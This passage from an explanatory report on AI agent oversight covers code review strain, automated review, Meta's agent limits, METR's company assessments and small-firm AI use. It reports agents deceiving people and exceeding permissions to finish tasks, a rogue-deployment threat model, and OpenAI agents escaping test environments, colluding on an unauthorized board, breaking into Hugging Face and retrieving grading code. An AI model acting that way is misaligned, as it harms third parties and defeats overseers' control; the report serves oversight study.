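The formula fits the company's record quite well. With 1.5 times as many reviewers and 3.1 times as many changes, it predicts that the share of changes with a human comment would fall from 39% to about 19%, and the actual share was 21%. A comment is only a rough sign of careful checking, since a reviewer can read closely and have nothing to add.

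A firm can add review hours, but they are expensive. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At eight hours a week each, 400 weekly hours of review take 50 reviewers. Doubling the number of changes would take 100 reviewers, or 16 hours a week from each of the 50.

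Of the respondents, 56% said that AI-assisted coding had made it harder to keep up, while 22% said it had made it easier. Almost half (47%) said they now more often did less thorough reviews than they wanted to, and 19% said they did so less often. One developer said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9% of the developers invited took part, and those struggling with review may have been more likely to respond.

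Human review has also declined in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 paper on open-source AI research software, found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line as signs of AI use increased. AI-written pull requests also received human review less often, typically by 8 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people probably account for it.

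Late adopters do not face this shortage yet, and the widening gap in agent use suggests the shortage is growing fastest among the heaviest users.

### Why so little of the extra code reaches users

The company's goal measured a middle step in software production. Someone still has to decide what to build, fit the changes together, test the result and release it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how far AI's gains extend through these stages. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone. The table shows the tools' combined effect at each stage.

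| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of edits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because agents that work alone account for 34 percentage points of the rise in commits, but the researchers could not measure their contribution to releases and counted it as zero. Without these agents, commits rose by about 145%, still far more than releases. The data cover public projects, not software that companies build for their own use.

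Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

[0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

times as much. The 0.25 inside the brackets is the weight of human effort, and the power of −3 reflects how poorly extra code substitutes for that effort. If the first stage doubles its output, the second produces 43% more, the third 25% more and the fourth 17% more. Even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by no more than 59%, because the people there can only handle so much.

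The researchers chose these numbers to fit the results for autocomplete, and they call the model highly stylized. Agents did better than the model predicts at several stages, probably because they also help with the later work. The limit should loosen as AI takes over more of the chain, but people then check less of the work.

Human review is only one of the later steps, and demand can also limit the gains from AI. The number of new iPhone apps rose to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, up from 30,000–50,000 before agents spread. But the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not rise.

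### What a stable revert rate shows about quality

Developers can undo a faulty change with a new pull request called a revert. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, even as human review thinned. This share should have risen if thinner review had let through many more changes that visibly broke the product, so the decline is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

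It is much weaker evidence against a slow decline. Developers usually revert a change because someone quickly notices that it broke something. An unexploited security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does working code that nobody at the firm understands.

The number of failures, which is what customers experience, can also grow while the failure rate stays the same. If 2% of changes need reverting, 800 changes a week produce 16 reverts and 1,600 produce 32.

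Developers can also fix a fault without reverting the change. By April 2026, AI use had raised reverts per developer 1.4-fold, bug fixes 2.6-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold. The extra fixes could be repairing new faults or clearing a backlog of old ones. He and colleagues looked at what developers did in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. Compared with other changes, it was no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but the data do not show whether a fix concerned the same code.

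### Automated review

An AI reviewer can read every change, which would remove the shortage of hours if its reviews were good enough. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested this on 1,000 past open-source pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time and cost about $3 per review. Five months earlier, the best result was 47.7%.

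Human reviewers had caught 50% of the same bugs, and together they and the agent caught 82.1%. But the 50% mostly reflects how the researchers built the test, since they collected about as many bugs that reviewers had caught as bugs that reviewers had missed. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

The agents did up to 25.5% worse on 800 pull requests from a large company's private code, where spotting a bug more often requires knowledge of the wider system. They also did worse on large changes, and AI tends to make changes larger. In one case every model approved a faulty line because the author's comment and description said it did the right thing. This could be worse when another AI system wrote the description. Yang and colleagues conclude that current agents can replace human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

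In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing, and most thought it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it did not find it easier to keep up. This does not prove that the tools fail to help, because overloaded reviewers may be the ones who turn to AI.

Respondents rated other measures as more useful, such as having authors check their work with AI before submitting it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, collected similar proposals, including having authors provide evidence in proportion to the risk and limiting the review queue. These measures shift some of the checking back to the author, who should know what the change is for.

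### Sampling by risk

A firm whose staff cannot review every code change can choose which ones they review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident. An AI reviewer then reads the low-risk changes, and those that pass can be merged without human review. In the paper's example, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

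At that rate, a firm with 1,600 changes a week could spend half an hour reviewing each of the riskiest 160 and cover 60% of the harmful ones in 80 hours. If it picked changes at random, it would need 400 hours to cover 50%. Reviewers would still miss some of the faults in the changes they read.

Meta's system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. These figures are weak evidence about the quality of the automated review, because the system picks changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. A better test would be to send a random sample of the low-risk changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

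Random checks would also show what the risk score misses. If a reviewer examines 100 automatically approved changes and finds no serious fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 24 faulty changes among 800. Checking another 100 each week for six weeks, and still finding none, would lower that limit to about 0.5% but take 50 hours a week.

### Limits on what agents may change

Meta also restricts its agents directly. Its code-editing agent, RACER, works from runbooks, each of which gives standing instructions for one kind of change. A runbook's changes can skip human review only if its past changes caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and rarely needed reverting. Some sensitive code is off limits, and approved changes wait for a set time so that a person can still reject them.

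Each runbook also has a daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. Reviewing 2,000 changes at one minute each would take a person 33 hours, so the waiting period offers little protection at that volume. A high cap limits the damage from a faulty runbook but doesn't make its changes easier to check.

Adams and colleagues do not report how much each restriction contributes to safety, so the case for them rests mainly on common sense. Firms can also loosen them. Meta lets its organizations choose their own risk thresholds, and one has set its threshold so loosely that the score no longer holds back changes from agents and other bots. That organization relies on the AI reviewer instead.

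## AI developers as users of their own agents

Meta, whose automated review system has merged hundreds of thousands of code changes, also trains its own AI models. Companies that both train models and use agents in their own work are the heaviest known users, and their agents do some of the work on the next model. Their staff also use new models before customers can buy them, so oversight that starts when a model goes on sale misses some of the most important use. Most of the evidence on these companies concerns agents, but Anthropic's code figures count everything its model Claude wrote, whether or not it was working as an agent.

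### Why developers are ahead of their customers

An AI developer crosses the adoption threshold long before most firms. Its fixed cost is low because the agent runs on the developer's own systems and the developer already employs the people who know the agent's weaknesses. Its gain per worker is high because much of the work is programming, and better tools also help it build a better product.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, started as a side project by Boris Cherny, an employee in an experimental division. According to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), engineers across the company flocked to it for months, and chief executive Dario Amodei asked whether Cherny was forcing them to use it. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and described them as among the earliest adopters of AI. OpenAI's staff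 have adopted their own company's agent at least as extensively, getting nearly all their tokens from Codex by June 2026.

Internal use comes before release because a developer can put a model to work as soon as training produces a usable version. Before selling the model, the developer must finish its safety tests, add protections against misuse and find enough computing power for customers. It may also decide to hold the model back.

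Outsiders who see only public models can misjudge how fast AI is advancing. In the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a pattern of one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, but that this pattern no longer fits once Anthropic's internal models are added to the chart.

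Faster progress also widens the gap between developers and their customers, even if the delay before release stays the same. Suppose a company uses each model for three months before selling it, so its staff are three months of progress ahead of its customers. If progress doubles in speed, that lead becomes equal to six months of progress at the old pace. Even a customer that adopts every new model on the day of release would fall further behind.

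### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic disclosed in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, Infobae reported. Each engineer's daily code contribution in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Code review that took an hour a week in 2024 would take more than 45 hours at the same speed, so Anthropic must be checking much of the code in some other way or less closely.

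The share of code written by AI is now nearly uninformative because it cannot rise much further. It also depends on what the company counts. In June, according to The Decoder, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code overall and over 80% of its production code, which runs in its products.

Writing code is also different from deciding what to build. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model development into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its engineering and research work combined in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work.

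Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models, so Claude was in effect judging how much of the work it had led. A model could easily overrate its own part, and a small change in the threshold for "led" could move the result by many percentage points. A steady bias would matter less for the trend, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to explain as rating error unless the way the models rated the work changed. Anthropic has reason to publish a high number because it sells Claude, but also a low one because the figure worries people who fear losing control of AI.

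Other internal results suggest that Claude is taking on more of the judgment in research. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

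The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the analysis, and was 1.4 with models from all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

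METR guesses that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's speedup, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, an 80% share means it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks with a clear goal, which suit agents best. It is weaker evidence on whether Claude is any better at choosing worthwhile research.

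An ordinary firm that uses agents heavily gets more invoices processed or more software written. An AI developer also gets better agents, which then do more of its work. If METR is right about the share due to AI, the gap between AI developers and everyone else may be self-reinforcing, unlike the gap between two retailers.

### METR's assessment of agents inside four companies

For years, outside safety checks focused on a model's release. OpenAI, for example, has let outside organizations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. These tests help a company decide whether to sell a model, but by then its own agents may have been running on that model for some time, with access to the company's code and computers.

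In early 2026, METR assessed companies instead of single models, and planned to repeat the exercise periodically whether or not a company was releasing a model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes while working out an answer. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

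The central question was whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without human knowledge or permission. METR organized the evidence much as a detective would:

- **Means.** Agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, at stealth and at anticipating an opponent.
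- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond their permissions in order to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme steps to gain lasting power.
- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behavior, but its quality varied and it was not fully reliable.

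METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three and could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change substantially within months as models improved.

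The second half of that judgment depends on the company looking for problems. An investigation starts when someone suspects a problem, and a company that has stopped reading most of what its agents produce has fewer chances to become suspicious.

METR is unusually open about the limits of the exercise, which it did not design to hold companies firmly to account. Any company could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. The report names four participants, but a fifth could have started and left without anyone outside knowing. A company with something embarrassing to hide would have had the strongest reason to leave, so the published findings probably look somewhat better than the truth.

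The companies could remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned removals only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also avoided inviting safety comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these decisions. However, no company had the right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR stands by its conclusions, and these limits probably affect what the report leaves out more than what it contains.

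### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, four months after METR's assessment period, agents at OpenAI caused the most serious known failure of oversight at an AI developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and ran the agents in separate environments meant to isolate them. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models.

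Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents used a message board between July 7 and 13 that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 joined the attack.

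The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. This fits the pattern METR described in the spring, in which agents overstep their limits to do well on a task and show no sign of seeking power for its own sake. That did little to reassure Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's supervision of the agents.

OpenAI fell short on each part of oversight. It intended the agents to work separately, but they cooperated in large numbers. The attack lasted several days, and OpenAI's staff did not stop it in time, whatever they could see of it. OpenAI says that five agents later changed evaluation settings on its research computers, on July 19, and retrieved private code used for grading. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, and the European Commission has reportedly asked how the company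 contains and tests its models.

The incident doesn't quite match METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew they were running. But it shows that the distinction is less clear than the definition suggests, since staff can know that 1,200 agents are running without knowing what they are working on.

The inquiry was also small for an event of this size. The three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and colleagues covered events up to July 13, but not those of July 19. They report that OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions except where noted.

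METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents, according to The Decoder. Outsiders would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and whether agents had deceived people or worked together. They would then look for the cause, such as a stage of training that rewarded the behavior, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would address it. Blocking one route out of a test environment would not help much if training kept rewarding agents for looking for another. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts from a narrower inquiry first.

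### Who may publish and who may redact

After the summer, both companies gave outsiders longer access. In a September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic announced the first such team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on October 15, two weeks after signing a White House accord with a similar pledge.

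A team of six METR employees has company laptops, desks and access to internal tools at Anthropic roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside large banks. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish.

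In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, each working within a scope agreed with the company. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage; Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks; and Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems. In *Scheming research*, Apollo Research calls for outsiders to assess training runs, which would let them look for problems before a model is finished.

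The terms differ in who controls what the public learns.

| Arrangement | Who publishes | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 (four companies) | METR, without company approval | Withdraw silently before approving the use of its information; remove any non-public information about itself |
| Study of Anthropic's pace, November 2026 | METR | Remove any non-public information; METR may say so, and say whether its findings depend on it |
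| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR, with no company veto | Require removals only in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Each assessor | Remove confidential information; ask for a delay |

On paper, Anthropic's terms for the embedded team are the strictest on the company. Its categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. "Confidential information" is much broader, since almost everything inside an AI developer is confidential. OpenAI's plan has the advantage of involving four organizations, which are less likely than one to miss the same problem or soften the same finding.

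Anthropic could remove anything it liked from METR's November study of the company's pace of AI R&D, which METR began in August. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take the conclusions largely on trust, although METR did publish a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

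*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. An outsider could notice the difference in tone only by seeing both versions, so METR's access was useful despite the redactions.

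Anthropic sets its own warning thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and decides when a model has crossed them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra went further, concluding from METR's study that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

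The effect of the embedded team's narrower terms will depend on how Anthropic applies its categories. The company regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, but a study of its pace needs that kind of evidence. If Anthropic interprets "how our models are built" to cover most of it, the next report could have as many gaps as this one, though METR would be free to say that it found the removals unjustified.

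### The most skilled overseers and the strongest pressure

There is a good case that AI developers are the firms best able to oversee agents, because they employ the people who trained the model. Those people can read its reasoning, change its training and build their own monitors. METR found in the spring that the most advanced models still relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning will probably work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has also begun to publish a measure of how well it oversees its agents, alongside measures of AI-led research and of how it divides its computing power.

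The opposite argument rests on the same companies' market position. They have the strongest agents, use them for work that affects every later model, and have rivals who would gain from any delay. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that on September 12 Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. METR's study found that Anthropic was improving its own models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had already written in a June essay that the world would be better off with the option of slowing or pausing. A company that slows down alone mostly loses ground, which helps explain how it can sincerely want a slowdown and keep accelerating.

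Competition also directly limits outside scrutiny. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because of competitors. The more valuable information is to competitors, the less likely the public is to see it, and every competitor would value knowing how much agents speed up research.

The main oversight measure the companies have offered is embedded assessors, which some critics consider a poor solution. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

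METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that it is not simply trying to please the company. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support the company's argument about automated research, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR disagreed with the company about the warning threshold and told readers that most of the key evidence was missing. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models.

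The objections about staff and authority are harder to answer. METR's study of Anthropic's pace took about 15 interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over 11 weeks. That is enough to check whether a company's account of itself is honest, but far too little to check what its agents do. Day-to-day oversight stays with the company's own staff, and skilled staff did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

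The comparison with bank examiners also fails on the most important point, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time, and would be most tempted to do so after a damaging finding. Ending it publicly would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection that it lacked in its spring assessment, when companies could withdraw without any public notice. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena the full version of METR's November report and whatever else Anthropic knows about the speedup.

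## Small firms: late adopters, start-ups built on agents, and unapproved use

Anthropic has its own risk assessment teams and can host six outside evaluators, but most small firms have nobody whose job includes checking an AI system. Some will get their first agent in an update to software they already use, which leaves the vendor largely in control. A few new companies plan from the start to rely on AI and keep their staff small. At many others, employees use AI tools that management never adopted. Nearly all the evidence on small firms concerns AI in general, and the surveys that ask about agents mostly cover larger organizations.

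### Agents that arrive with software a firm already uses

Suppose a building-supplies firm with eight employees has used the same accounting software for years. An update adds an invoice agent, and the office manager clicks on a notice to turn it on. Nobody decides who will check the agent's work, so the vendor's default settings stay in place. They determine whether the agent waits for approval, which mailboxes and records it can read, how long its logs last, and who gets a warning when something goes wrong. Security staff at a large company would review these settings, but this firm relies mainly on the defaults to control the agent.

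Some owners will not know that they have an agent, so they will not check it. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), workers may not realize that specialized software contains AI.

A vendor can change oversight at thousands of firms by changing one default setting. Suppose 100,000 small firms use an agent that asks for approval by default, and only 5% ever change its settings. If the vendor turns that default off, the other 95,000 firms lose the check without having decided to.

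Vendors can raise standards in the same way. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of micro businesses (fewer than ten employees) required two-factor login, up from 35% a year earlier. Some of that rise probably came from software companies starting to require it.

Even careful defaults protect a small firm less than a large one. Microsoft's invoice agent requires a supervisor to review each draft, but in an eight-person firm the supervisor may also be the person who adds suppliers and pays them. A larger company would split those jobs so that someone else could catch a mistake or fraud. Microsoft keeps a record of the agent's prompts and responses for 20 days, so an owner who checks the bank account once a month could also find a wrong payment after the record is gone.

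Outside cyber security providers could fill part of this gap. The UK government found that 44% of micro businesses used one, up from 39%. A provider could check the agent settings of hundreds of clients, and would notice sooner than any of them if a vendor changed a default. But the contract would have to include this task, and an owner who does not know the firm uses an agent will not ask for it.

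### Start-ups with few staff and AI in the product

Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared start-ups that build their business around AI with other start-ups of the same age and industry. The sample covered companies from Y Combinator, a program that funds and advises new firms, and other US start-ups with venture capital. The AI-native start-ups had 25% fewer employees but similar valuations. Their share of engineers was 13% higher, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower.

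Because AI-native start-ups are also smaller than comparable firms, they have about 36% fewer managers (0.75 × 0.85 = 0.64). They have about 15% fewer engineers (0.75 × 1.13 = 0.85), although engineers make up a larger share of their staff. If such a firm produces as much as its peers, each person has more work to check.

Staff at AI-native firms do not necessarily use agents heavily. According to Buteau, who summarizes business research on a personal website, 990 of the 2,891 Y Combinator companies in the data had labeled themselves as AI companies. The workforce records date from January 2025, before Codex and Claude Code went on sale. AI start-ups were 2.6 times as likely as others to name tools such as ChatGPT or Cursor in job advertisements, but naming them did not predict a smaller team. Job advertisements are a crude measure of what staff use, so internal tools may matter more than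 this result suggests.

Having AI in the product did predict smaller teams. About 43% of the AI start-ups sold products meant to automate a whole task, and AI-native companies that provide services were roughly 70% smaller than their peers. Buteau gives the example of Gamma, a presentation tool with about 30 employees and millions of users. If all 30 employees spent a 40-hour week checking the output of one million of its users, they would have about four seconds per user.

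Customers therefore have to do most of the checking themselves. Checking a slide deck is easy because the customer looks at it before presenting it. It is harder to check an agent that matches incoming payments and writes to people who owe money, because the customer bought it to stop doing that work. A late adopter that buys such an agent from a 15-person company depends on defaults chosen by a team with few managers and little time for each customer.

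Small teams also have advantages, since their founders probably know every agent the company runs, whereas leaders of many large companies do not. Founders may also choose to delegate less. Buteau reports that a study of 199 founders by Colaiacovo and Koning found that their willingness to delegate mattered as much as what they believed AI could do.

Start-ups of this kind probably account for only a small part of the higher AI use among the smallest US firms. Many of those firms are young, and payment records confirm that new firms start using AI sooner. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) covers 4.6 million small firms with accounts at the bank. It found that 6.5% of firms that first appeared in the data in 2025 paid for an AI tool in their first month, compared with 1.2% of the 2019 group. But the median firm paying for AI in 2025 spent only about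 $28 a month, roughly the price of one subscription. These records leave out free tools and AI inside other software, so they miss the building-supplies firm's AI use.

### Workers who use AI that their firm has not adopted

Workers at 23% of US firms used AI for their tasks in the winter of 2025–26, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. TinyFish, a company that makes AI agents, reports from the full paper that respondents reported both kinds of use at 14.4% of firms, only worker use at 6.8%, and only use in a business function at 2.5%. Nearly a third of the firms with worker use (6.8 out of 21.2) had not formally adopted AI.

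As TinyFish points out, the 6.8% does not measure unauthorized use. The question about the firm covers the previous two weeks, while the one about workers covers six months, so a firm where someone tried a chatbot in September and then stopped could count as having worker use without adoption. One person also answers both questions for the firm, so the figure includes only use that person knows about.

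Comparing firms' answers with workers' answers suggests that a good deal of AI use goes unnoticed. Firms where respondents reported worker use employ 41% of workers, and about the same share of the labor force used generative AI for work in the worker survey that Allen uses. Without unnoticed use, both figures could be right only if every worker at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. If half of the workers at those firms used it, they would make up about 20% of the labor force. The remaining 21% who used it would work at firms that reported no such use, or in areas that the Census Bureau leaves out, such as government.

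The size of this hidden group is uncertain because the surveys define AI use differently and few firms answered the Census Bureau's survey. But the group is unlikely to have shrunk. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* finds that the share of US workers using generative AI for their jobs has reached 45%.

German workers report the same pattern. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in the second half of 2024 for *Low Barriers, High Stakes*. About 64% used some kind of AI at work, and 20% used it often. Only around a third of the users said their employer had introduced their main tool, so roughly 43% of all employees mainly used a tool their employer had not introduced. By comparison, surveys of German workplaces have found that 10% to 25% use AI.

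A tool "not introduced by the employer" is not necessarily unapproved, since a manager may know about it and have no objection. An IBM study in Canada measured the use of approved tools more directly. It found that 79% of office workers used AI but only 25% used approved platforms managed by their company, according to the Business Council of Alberta.

Arntz and colleagues also found that employees whose employer had introduced their main AI tool used AI more often, received more training and reported larger productivity gains. Their employers were also more likely to use AI to supervise them, which is different from supervising the AI.

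So far, most of this use seems fairly harmless. *Microstructure* found that among US firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing and about half for finding information. The main dangers are leaks of confidential information and mistakes in documents.

Agents would make unapproved use more serious. If an employee connects a personal agent to the company's mailbox or customer records, the agent works through the employee's login, so the company's logs record the agent's actions as the employee's. Microsoft's invoice agent, by contrast, has a separate identity. The personal agent also sends its approval requests to the employee, who installed it to save time and has little reason to review them closely.

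In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), 21.1% of organizations said they could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. The share unable to tell whether employees used any unsanctioned AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year. AvePoint, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling company data and benefits if customers worry about this. Part of the rise may also reflect progress, since organizations have to look for hidden use before they realize how little they can see.

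TinyFish compares the situation with spreadsheets, which employees adopted widely in the 1980s. Specific rules for controlling them came only in the mid-2000s, after a series of expensive failures. The comparison probably understates the risk from agents, because an agent can send the wrong email or change a customer's record before anyone looks, while a wrong formula does no damage until someone uses the result.

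A ban might not reduce this risk, because employees who already hide their use could continue. Offering an approved tool seems more promising. According to Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), even at companies where AI was in daily use, just under 60% of workers had access to company-approved tools, and the rest had to do without or find their own.

### Surveys of AI governance

Between December 2025 and January 2026, McKinsey surveyed about 500 organizations to score how well they govern AI. The survey covered strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance and, for the first time, controls on agents. The average score was 2.3 out of 4, up from 2.0 a year earlier. Sources differ on whether the scale starts at 0 or 1. State of AI, a website that summarizes such surveys, gives 1 as the minimum, while McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust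 Maturity Survey*, which covers the previous round, gives 0. The average score is 58% of the way up the scale if it starts at 0, but 43% if it starts at 1.

Organizations with a clearly accountable function for responsible AI averaged 2.6, and those without one averaged 1.8. If every organization belonged to one of these groups, about five in eight had such a function, since 0.625 × 2.6 + 0.375 × 1.8 = 2.3. Naming someone responsible costs almost nothing and may help a small firm, but organizations that create such a function probably also have more staff and money for everything else on McKinsey's list, which could explain some of the gap.

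Maturity scores also closely tracked spending, according to Oriserve's *McKinsey’s 2026 AI Trust Survey Discovery*, whose comparison involves organizations spending $25 million. The median small firm that pays for AI spends about $340 a year on it. Even among McKinsey's respondents, only about 30% reached level 3 or higher in governing agents, though 41% of financial companies did.

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. It found that 21% of companies had a mature model for governing autonomous agents and 23% used agents at least moderately. From these totals alone, anywhere from none to nearly all of the companies using agents could have had mature governance. Within two years, 74% expected to use agents at least moderately. If they did and governance did not improve, at least 53% of companies would be using agents without a mature model.

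Companies will probably improve their governance in that time, and many may also fall short of their plans for agents. Respondents to both surveys judged their own organizations, and the firms that ran the surveys sell advice on AI. Deloitte interviewed only leaders at companies that already used AI every day, so its results cannot show how late adopters would cope. One of those leaders had discovered that their company had no clear list of the AI systems it was running, which suggests that even large, experienced users can miss basic steps.

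### Do late adopters oversee agents badly?

The link between management scores and AI use suggested that late adopters would oversee agents poorly. Official security statistics allow a rough check of this, at least for small firms, because an agent usually acts through somebody's account, and a firm with weak control of its accounts will struggle to control its agents.

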